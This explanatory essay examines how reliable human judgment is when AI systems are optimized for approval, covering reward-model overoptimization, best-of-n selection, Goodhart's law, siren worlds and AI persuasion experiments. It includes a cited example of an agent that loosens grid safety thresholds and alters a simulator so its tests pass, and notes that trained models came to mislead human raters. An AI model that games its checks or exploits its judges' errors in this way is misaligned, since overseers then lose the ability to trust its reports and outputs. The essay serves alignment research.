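# How reliable human judgment is on adversarial and unfamiliar inputs

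## What it means to aim an AI at human judgment

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people want them to. Most of its working methods depend on human judgment at some point. People say which of a system's outputs they prefer, and developers adjust the system to produce more like them. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (May 2026), find such judgments at every stage of the work, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems and overseeing them while they carry out tasks. They also think that researchers have examined these judgments surprisingly little. People learned to judge on ordinary material, mostly written by other people for ordinary reasons. A system under heavy pressure to win approval can produce material unlike this, and how reliable human judgment is on such material is an open question, though it can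 be partly measured.

### A judge who has not read the book

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. A labeler (a person paid to rate outputs) needed more than twelve hours on average to read one book and more than another hour to summarize it, so the researchers split up the work. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, a model summarized each passage, and the same model then summarized the summaries, level by level, until one summary of the whole book remained. At the upper levels, a labeler who had not read the book saw a set of model-written summaries and picked the better of two candidate summaries of that set. The instructions were to judge each candidate only against the set.

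In this arrangement the labeler is the judge, and the labeler's choice is the verdict. Ground truth is a correct answer that someone can establish without relying on that judge. For matters of fact, the novel provides the ground truth. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for "their hand". The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is a request to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that it was a request for her hand in marriage. A labeler who sees only the same passage cannot catch this error, and could well prefer the confident but wrong summary to a vaguer, correct one.

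Overall quality is harder to check than a fact about the plot. To measure it, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads and had two labelers read each one in full, write a summary, and rate the models' summaries on a scale of 1 to 7. A little over 5 percent of the best model's summaries got a 6, but their average rating was well below that of the human summaries. The full-book ratings were also significantly lower than the ratings for any of the individual steps. Small errors had accumulated from level to level, which judges who looked at only one level at a time could not see.

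Even the readers of the whole book, who were better placed to judge, agreed with each other on the relative quality of model summaries just under 80 percent of the time. Some tasks allow a firmer check than human judgment. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of computer code that human judges cannot assess by reading it. Running the code settles at least part of the question. More generally, the agenda assumes that the quality of outputs is knowable in theory, perhaps from their consequences, even when nobody can discern it at the time.

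### Feedback, predictor and target

Human judgment has three roles in projects that aim an AI at it, and discussions of alignment often confuse them. Feedback consists of the verdicts people have given on a system's outputs. A predictor is a model trained on those verdicts to guess what people would say about new outputs. The target is what the system is meant to achieve, which designers sometimes define as "whatever a human would judge to be good".

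Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a system on human feedback. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied it to summarizing Reddit posts in three steps. First, models write several summaries of a post, and labelers choose the better of two. Second, the researchers train a reward model that gives each summary a score r. Training adjusts the scores to make σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) as high as possible across the labelers' choices, where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Third, the summarizing model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the summarizing model towards summaries that score well. The researchers subtract the penalty β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) from each score, where π is the probability that the current model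 gives to summary y of post x, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The penalty discourages the model from drifting into text unlike any the reward model was trained on.

A model trained to predict human judgments can get them wrong. Stiennon and colleagues optimized summarizers against an early reward model, some lightly and some heavily, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preference. The final version had a milder fault. When labelers edited a summary in a way that both improved and shortened it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time.

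The judges can also be wrong about the target, and predicting their judgments better doesn't correct this. In an earlier project with several of the same researchers, labelers favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the researchers thought the results were fairly poor. A perfect predictor of those labelers would have taught the model to copy. For the Reddit work, the team trained its labelers closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The labelers came to agree with the researchers on 77 percent of a set of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73 percent). The team defined the task as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", so the target was still human judgment, but the researchers' rather than the labelers'.

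If designers define a good summary as whatever the labelers prefer, the labelers can't be mistaken. Hardly anyone would accept this for a summary that misreports the marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*, which is false however many labelers like it. Plans for aiming an AI at human judgment therefore tend to target idealized judgment, which is what the person would say if they had read the book, had time to think and weren't being manipulated. Labelers can be mistaken about this target, but nobody can observe it directly.

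### Why refer to human judgment at all

The main reason to aim an AI at human judgment is that, for many goals, nobody can write down a better target. Leike, Krueger and colleagues pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that an Atari game comes with a score, while running a business or answering someone's email does not. For tasks like these, the objective exists only in the user's intentions, and the user may grasp it only implicitly. Some tasks do have formulas, but they tend to be poor proxies. Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE, a standard measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. It agreed with labelers about 57 percent of the time on summaries from a model trained without human feedback, and about 50 percent, no better than chance, on summaries from a model trained with it.

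The case for human judgment is comparative. It also assumes, as Leike and colleagues state openly, that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. If so, people can train systems to do things they could not do themselves. Leike and colleagues admit that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can take as much work as answering it, although they think that also asking for an explanation restores the advantage. But "easier" refers to labour or insight, and an easy verdict may still be wrong. Wu and colleagues' labelers could evaluate quickly because they had not read the books. More fundamentally, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values.

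### Christiano's approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, who later led the team behind the Reddit summaries, described human judgment as a target for AI in an early essay from December 2014. He imagined a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this approval-directed behaviour and contrasted it with goal-directed behaviour, in which an agent picks whatever action best serves its own objective.

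An obvious drawback of approval direction is that an agent playing chess makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, and Hugh may be a mediocre player. Christiano accepted this because he expected several advantages. Hugh has to assess only the next action, so he doesn't need to be wise enough to evaluate the entire future. The designers can start with a weak agent and an ordinary human, then strengthen both together. Mistakes in the set-up should also have mild consequences. If Hugh is bored and rates carelessly, he gets a half-hearted assistant, whereas a designer who writes down a slightly wrong goal may get a capable opponent with a reason to hide the problem.

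Christiano also saw the problem that matters most for the reliability of judges: Hugh might rate an action highly because he does not understand it, and an agent that maximizes his ratings might find that action and take it. Christiano suggested applying the same rule inside the agent, so that Hugh would also approve of each step of its reasoning. Such an agent would not search for Hugh's mistakes, since Hugh would not approve of the search. Christiano at first doubted that one could get approval-directed agents by searching over candidate systems and selecting on behaviour alone. He later withdrew that conclusion and made it his main priority either to handle this setting or to identify the exact obstacle.

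The argument from the bored overseer seems to me to have a weakness, because careless ratings are harmless only as long as nothing searches hard for the places where they are too high. Later work has still built on the approach. On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner described MONA, a training method in which each action earns one reward for its immediate result and another for how much sense it makes to humans in the long term.

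### Adversarial inputs and unfamiliar ones

An input is adversarial if it was selected or built because it makes the judge err. This doesn't require any intent to deceive, since a training procedure that keeps whatever scores well can select such inputs by itself. An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the cases on which the judge's abilities were developed or tested. Strong optimization tends to produce inputs that are both, but neither property implies the other.

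Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models to stand in for human judges, using only summaries of Reddit posts. They also tested the models on summaries of news articles, which were out-of-distribution but not chosen to cause mistakes. The larger model agreed with labelers on 66.5 percent of the news comparisons, almost as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9 percent).

Conversely, a familiar input can be adversarial. Marriage proposals like the one in the summary are common in novels. The model wrote that sentence by mistake, so it was not adversarial. But suppose a developer generates a hundred summaries of the passage and keeps the one that labelers without access to the book like best, which wins because a proposal makes a better story than an unexplained hand. The same sentence is now adversarial because it was selected for its appeal to the labelers. Its wording gives no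 sign of this, so finding the sentence familiar offers a judge little protection.

### Errors that more judges can remove, and errors they cannot

Random error varies from one verdict to the next with no consistent direction, while systematic error recurs on the same kind of input. Suppose a summary deserves the score q, and judge i gives it q + b + eᵢ, where b is an error that all the judges share and eᵢ is random, independent between judges and zero on average. The average of n verdicts is q + b plus a random remainder, whose typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging the verdicts of a hundred judges therefore cuts the typical random error to a tenth of a single judge's, but doesn't change b.

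When judges choose between two outputs, adding more judges can make the majority less accurate. If each judge independently picks the right output with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.72, this is 0.81. But if the passage about the hand misleads most readers, so that p is 0.3, the probability is only 0.22, and it is even lower for a larger panel.

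When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority vote of three labelers on part of their data, agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 percent. It would have risen to 81 percent if the labelers' errors were independent and the researchers' judgments were always correct. Errors shared among the labelers may explain some of the gap, but so may the researchers' own inconsistency, and we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

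Psychologists have catalogued many errors that people share. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, mentions anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, and context effects, in which an irrelevant third option changes people's preference between two others. *AI alignment is a human problem* lists five bottlenecks in human supervision. One of them, limited attention, probably produces a good deal of random error, which pooling judgments can reduce. Pooling helps less with biased judgment, limited counterfactual reasoning and lack of expertise, because a whole panel can have them in common. The fifth bottleneck is plural and contested values, over which two judges can disagree without either having made a mistake.

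Changing the procedure can sometimes help where adding judges cannot. Labelers who have just read a post may all fill the gaps in an ambiguous summary without noticing. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had labelers write down their interpretation of each summary before they saw the post, and found that this revealed ambiguities. That fix depended on knowing what the error was. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Errors on these tasks can go undetected. According to the forum post *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, human science copes partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize each other's work. Research that relies on one AI model, or a few closely related ones, loses much of that protection.

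### Reliable on which cases?

Any figure for a judge's reliability applies to a particular mix of cases. In the Reddit project, labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65 percent, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 percent, for the most proficient on the easiest. An optimizer changes the mix by selecting the outputs that score highest, including those that do so by mistake. How quickly the mistakes come to dominate depends on how many candidates it searches and how common the judge's errors are among them. Wei Dai has raised a similar worry about human values, which may also be unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

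The early reward model in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment was a useful judge under light optimization, but under heavy optimization its scores tended to run opposite to the labelers' preferences. Labelers could see that it had failed because the optimization had exploited the reward model's errors and not theirs. When a system optimizes directly for human approval, the labelers are in the reward model's position. They may be unreliable on the cases the optimizer produces even if they are reliable on every ordinary case tested, and detecting this requires a method that does not depend on their judgment.

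## How selecting for approval finds a judge's errors

The simplest optimizer to analyse is best-of-n selection. A system writes n candidate outputs, the judge scores each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Developers use this method because it improves results without further training. The number of candidates, n, directly measures optimization pressure. A short calculation shows how a judge who does well on ordinary outputs can still choose terrible ones.

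Each output has a true value V. The judge reports a score S = V + E, where E is the judge's error. Selection depends only on S, but users care about the winner's V.

### Ordinary errors

Suppose first that V and E are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge is then fairly good. Given two random outputs, it scores the better one higher 75 percent of the time, close to the rate at which the Reddit labelers agreed with the researchers.

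The score S is the sum of two independent standard normal variables, V and E, so its standard deviation is √2. If m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the winner's expected score is √2·m(n). Because V and E have the same distribution, each contributes half of any given score on average, so the winner's expected true value is half of √2·m(n), or m(n)/√2.

With 10 candidates, m(n) is about 1.54, so the winner has an expected score of 2.18 and an expected true value of 1.09. With 10,000 candidates, the figures are 5.45 and 2.72. Half of the apparent gain is error at every n, but the true value keeps rising, though slowly, because m(n) grows roughly as √(2 log n). Going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 adds only 0.43 to the expected true value.

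*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the overestimate to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. In this first case the curse is mild, and anyone who knows how noisy the judge is can get an unbiased estimate by halving the winning score.

### One flawed output in a thousand

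Now suppose that one output in 1,000 has a flaw that the judge mistakes for brilliance. Its true value is −3, but it always scores 10. All other outputs behave as before. An ordinary output would have to be about seven standard deviations above the mean to score 10, so a flawed output wins practically whenever the candidates include one. They include none with probability 0.999ⁿ, and then the earlier calculation applies. The winner's expected true value is

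0.999ⁿ · m(n)/√2 + (1 − 0.999ⁿ) · (−3).

For n = 100, this is 0.9048 × 1.773 − 0.0952 × 3, or about 1.32.

| Candidates (n) | True value without the flaw | Chance that a flawed output wins | Judge's score with the flaw | True value with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 2.25 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 4.16 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63.2% | 8.01 | −1.05 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | 10.00 | −3.00 |

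The true value peaks at about 1.37, with around 60 candidates. Somewhere between 500 and 600 candidates, selection becomes worse than taking an output at random. The judge's scores rise throughout, so they don't show the decline.

Ordinary tests of the judge would do little to reveal the flaw either. The flaw lowers the judge's accuracy on random pairs of outputs, which is otherwise 75 percent, by less than 0.2 percentage points. A spot check of 100 random outputs has a 90 percent chance of including no flawed outputs. Even if the check includes one, the checker needs another way to determine that output's true quality, because the judge will give it a 10.

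The same thing happens beyond this artificial example. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank outputs by score and write u for an output's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. With n candidates, the winner's position has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1 percent about half the time. If Q(u) is the average true value of outputs at position u, the winner's expected true value is the integral of Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. An error confined to the top fraction δ of scores therefore has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, which is 1,000 in the example. Only the order of the scores matters, so the true values in the table would be the same if the flawed output scored a million instead of 10.

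### Light tails, heavy tails and Goodhart's law

Whether selection keeps helping depends largely on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A very high score can come from a very good output, a very large error, or a moderate amount of both. If true value and error each follow a standard normal distribution, their probability densities fall in proportion to e^(−x²/2). An error of 6 alone is then far rarer than an error of 3 together with a true value of 3, so the highest scores go to outputs that are good as well as overrated. When large errors are more common than this, a huge error becomes the most likely explanation of a top score.

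In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens to the average true value of outputs that score above a threshold as the threshold rises. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) times the probability of exceeding x grows without limit for every t > 0. If the error is independent of true value and its tail is sufficiently heavy compared with that of true value, the average true value of the selected outputs returns to the average for all outputs, so selection achieves nothing. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected outputs grows without limit.

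Gui and colleagues find an intermediate case when true value is bounded. With normal errors, the winner's true value approaches the maximum as the number of candidates grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially, it levels off between the average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from Student's t distribution, it rises and then falls back to the average. But the fall can come very late. In their simulations, one heavy-tailed distribution still showed no decline at 512 candidates, the largest number they tried. A rise over the range tested is therefore weak evidence that the rise will continue with more candidates.

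The flaw in the worked example drives the winner's true value to −3, whereas the worst outcome these theorems predict is a return to the average. The result is worse because the outputs that the judge overrates most are also bad, so the error is not independent of true value. Gui and colleagues show that even normally distributed errors can make the result worse than random selection if their spread is greatest for the worst outputs. In one of their simulations where selection failed, the judge's ranking accuracy was 82.8 percent. Human judges might well have errors of this kind if bad work varies more than good work in how convincing it looks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formalization that does not assume it.

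These results are all versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes four mechanisms behind the law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. The ordinary errors above are examples of regressional Goodhart, in which the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. The flawed output is closer to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to cases where the correlation no longer holds.

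The other two mechanisms, causal and adversarial Goodhart, also matter here. In causal Goodhart, a feature is correlated with quality, but changing it does not change quality. Longer answers may tend to be better because well-informed people write more, but padding an answer does not improve it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes adversarial Goodhart as someone deliberately gaming the measure.

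### Searching over whole futures

In 2014, Stuart Armstrong applied similar reasoning to the choice of an entire future. He imagined a confined, hostile superintelligence that can influence the world only by designing possible futures for people to inspect. The future they approve will come about. The superintelligence would design what Armstrong called a siren world, which the inspectors would find irresistible but which would contain horrors buried too deep in its details for them to discover. It could hide these horrors because a future universe is vastly more complicated than any set of tests people could apply to it.

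Armstrong then dropped the assumption of a hostile designer. If siren worlds are possible, an unrestricted search for the future that inspectors like best may find one without anybody intending it. Armstrong took seriously the reply that good futures should outnumber siren worlds, because making people happy is simpler than making them miserable and concealing it. But he had a second worry, which he called marketing worlds. These need not conceal anything terrible, but they are chosen because everything in them serves to impress the inspectors, which may leave very little that is good. For example, puppets could constantly announce that they are happy, which people in a good future would not do. More rounds of inspection do not solve the problem, because the search then favours whatever passes all of them.

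Armstrong's remedy was to search less. One way is to choose at random among the futures that people judge acceptable. In the worked example, choosing at random among outputs that score above 2 gives an expected true value of about 1.27, which does not fall as the number of candidates grows. Quantilization, discussed later, is a more careful form of this idea. Another way is to restrict the options. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions allow about 33 million futures, which Armstrong thought too few to be likely to include a marketing world, provided that none of the decisions was to switch on an AI that itself optimizes for approval.

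One objection is that a narrower search need not contain a smaller proportion of bad futures. Armstrong answered that the proportion need not change, but the search has to be large enough to include an acceptable future and small enough to miss the siren worlds. This works only if siren worlds are much rarer than acceptable ones, which is plausible but remains an assumption.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a related mathematical argument about an agent that knows how its environment works and maximizes a fixed proxy for its designer's preferences over outcomes. The paper proves a lower bound on how much information about the true preferences the proxy must contain for the agent to avoid catastrophe. The bound is the product of a factor that grows as safe outcomes become rarer and 1/p, where p is the highest probability with which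 a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. When p is tiny, any one safe outcome the designer specifies will probably be unattainable, so the designer has to supply a huge list of alternatives.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could rule out this failure after noticing it, but could not rule out every other failure in advance. The main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the agent cannot use what it learns about one to predict the others. Human preferences are surely more regular than this. Marklund and colleagues argue that regularity would not help enough, but they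 analyse only a stylized form of it, in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value. They also show that an agent with a limited proxy can do better than an uninformed one if it optimizes weakly enough, which fits the peak at around 60 candidates in the worked example.

### Measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of outputs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

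They measured how far optimization had moved the language model by the KL divergence, which is the log(π/π₀) from Stiennon and colleagues' penalty, averaged over the optimized model's outputs. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for its square root and R for the gain in gold score, the curves that fitted best were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

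The constants α and β depend on the proxy. On the first curve, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and the optimized model is worse than the original past d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their scores stayed more reliable as optimization increased. More data also helped, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance at any size. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same distance. In this set-up the KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the best gold score at a given distance, although the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because independent normal errors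 like those in the first worked case could not have produced it.

These curves describe a predictor's errors, not a human judge's. The gold model's verdict counted as the truth by definition. Gao and colleagues note that real labelers may prefer an output that only appears to do what they want, a further source of over-optimization that the experiments leave out. The mathematics of selection also applies to a human judge, but the experiments don't estimate α and β for one.

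*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model on preferences without building a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fit these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score, so overoptimization occurs even without an explicit reward model.

Khalaf and colleagues analyzed such curves mathematically and conclude that, for best-of-n selection and several related methods, true value either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the best n is at the turning point. Gui and colleagues conclude only that the curve can't turn more often than Q(u), which relates an output's position to its true value. A judge with several separate weaknesses could therefore produce several turns, and the first peak might not be the highest.

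The amount of feedback limits how far developers can safely optimize. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among normal draws using M comparisons, with the KL divergence limited to K. Leaving aside how well comparisons carry over between prompts, the largest possible gain grows in proportion to √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization follows distinctions that the data cannot support. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gain, though log M did almost as well at 99.0 percent.

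Because the gain grows so slowly, doubling it where data are the limit requires raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power. The theory is also optimistic in assuming that labeling errors are random. It doesn't account for the flawed output that always scores 10, where more labels from the same judge would only confirm the error.

Gui and colleagues looked for drops in accuracy using public data on tasks with checkable answers. The data covered 13 learned reward models and five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses were on average at least as good as a random response. All six exceptions involved writing code. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. With three others, any selection lowered accuracy, by as much as 17.1 points.

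This is fairly reassuring about modest selection on these tasks. A reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy also predicted where limiting n would help, almost as well as a test of its top scores did, so the worked example may exaggerate how little an ordinary check reveals. But 32 responses are unlikely to include an error that occurs once in 1,000. To look further into the tail, Kwa and colleagues used a reward model to score 16,000 outputs from a chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for high-scoring text and found strings that the chat model would almost never write, but these scored only about two points above the chat model's average. These results suggest that the reward model's errors were light-tailed, but they don't establish that people's errors are.

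### Optimizers that learn and judges that learn

Best-of-n selection does not change how often candidates are flawed. In the worked example, each candidate has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, no matter how large n is. Training, however, can make flawed outputs more common.

Suppose a developer trains the system on S with the KL penalty at strength β. The optimal policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(S/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. At β = 2, flawed outputs rise from 0.1 percent of the total to about 10 percent. At β = 1, they make up 89 percent, and the average true value is about −2.6. The size of the score matters here, unlike in best-of-n selection. If the judge gave flawed outputs a 5 instead of a 10, they would make up about 5 percent of the total at β = 1.

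Kwa and colleagues show that the KL penalty can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. A policy can behave almost exactly like the original system but, very rarely, produce an output with an enormous score. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence stays close to zero, even though its outputs may be no better than the original system's. They note that this is only one family of high-scoring policies and that training might not find it. Capping the scores would prevent this failure.

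An optimizer that has learned what the judge gets wrong could also build flawed outputs on purpose, and then it would hardly matter how rare such outputs were to begin with. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of this, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that were. Later experiments trained models that came to mislead human raters.

The judge in the worked example never learns, which makes the example too pessimistic. If someone teaches the judge to score the flaw correctly, the expected true value at 1,000 candidates rises from −1.05 to about 2.29. Developers do something similar when they collect fresh feedback on the optimized system's outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance into k such rounds adds β·d·log k to the final gold score, assuming for simplicity that α and β stay constant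 across rounds. The gain comes from a smaller extremal effect, and regressional error remains.

If the checker has access to ground truth, checking winners is a much better way to find the flaw than checking random outputs. A single winner from 1,000 candidates has a 63 percent chance of being flawed, whereas a hundred random outputs have less than a 10 percent chance of including a flawed one.

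## Arguments built to persuade: what the experiments measure

The worked example assumed that the judge had a flaw that would fool it. Persuasion experiments are the most direct way to test whether real people have weaknesses that an AI can exploit through argument. In these experiments, a language model tries to talk people into something, and researchers measure how much they change their minds.

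### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the experiments follow the same plan. Participants rate how strongly they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each of them to a persuader or to a control group, whose members chat about something neutral or have no conversation. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, in percentage points, adjusted for participants' initial ratings. Some researchers contact the participants again weeks or months later to see how much of the change remains.

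Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation, so a difference afterwards comes either from the conversation or from chance. The control group is necessary because people who answer the same question twice in half an hour often give two different numbers, even when nobody has tried to persuade them.

An average effect of 10 points may mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in ten moved by 100 and the others did not move. Experiments with quiz questions usually report the share of people who end up choosing the persuader's answer, which includes people who would have chosen it anyway. A figure of 67 percent from a quiz and one of 13 points from an opinion survey therefore measure different things.

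### Persuadable or unreliable?

A large persuasive effect can reflect good judgment. A doctor who changes a diagnosis because a colleague points out a missed test result is doing the job well. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to what each person had said. Belief in the theories fell by about 20 percent. Assuming the theories were false, the arguments made these people's beliefs more accurate.

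A judge's reliability depends on whether false claims persuade the judge as often as true ones do. Suppose an AI argues for the true answer in half of its conversations and for a false one in the other half. If people adopt both equally often, their agreement with the AI is no evidence that its answer is true. If they adopt the true answers more often, their agreement is evidence, and it becomes stronger as the gap widens.

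Measuring that gap requires ground truth, which trivia questions have but most political questions lack. The experiments with the most participants and the most skilled human opponents are about politics, so they mainly measure how much an AI can sway a judge.

### AI against expert persuaders

Early comparisons between AI and human persuaders gave inconsistent results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to differences in context between studies. Also, many of the human persuaders were ordinary online workers with little reason to try hard.

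Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with expert human persuaders in four experiments, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. Three of the experiments concerned ten UK policy proposals. Each participant discussed a proposal with a human or an AI, without knowing which, for a median of 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by providing information.

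The weakest human opponents were a representative sample of online workers. A stronger group consisted of roughly the top tenth of 1,154 contestants in a four-round persuasion tournament. A third group consisted of elite debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The last group consisted of professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each group except the representative sample won £1,000.

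| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament qualifiers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave the debaters eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The last row of the table compares the coached debaters with the AI's results in that experiment alone. By the same method, the uncoached debaters had been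 6.0 points behind the AI.

Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, whereas the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and its checkable claims dropped from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

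This suggests that the AI won by fitting more material into the same conversation, not by having a rhetorical skill that people lack. But the 89 percent is a correlation between group averages, and the groups also differed in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say whether each claim adds a little, whether a larger number makes it more likely that one of them suits the listener, or whether people take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The difference matters for assessing judgment, because a listener who is impressed that there are 37 claims, instead of weighing them and finding them good, is making a systematic error.

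The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or, in the control group, with an AI about a non-political topic. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. On average, people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more.

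Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio compares the increases over the control group, not the total sums donated, and it is imprecise because the interval for the canvassers' increase runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The direct difference between AI and canvassers is estimated more precisely, at 14.7 pence with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The experiment shows that AI persuasion extends from opinions to small sums of money. It does not measure whether people decided well, and giving money to a children's charity is hard to call an error of judgment.

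### What happens to accuracy as persuasion rises

A political question may have no correct answer, but the claims a persuader makes about it can still be true or false. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the persuaders' claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

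The experiments tested what makes a model persuasive. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, although the researchers believe they are the same size, so the developer's later training probably mattered more than size. Giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.4 points on average, and always less than 1 point.

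The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which human campaigners encourage people to talk about their own experiences.

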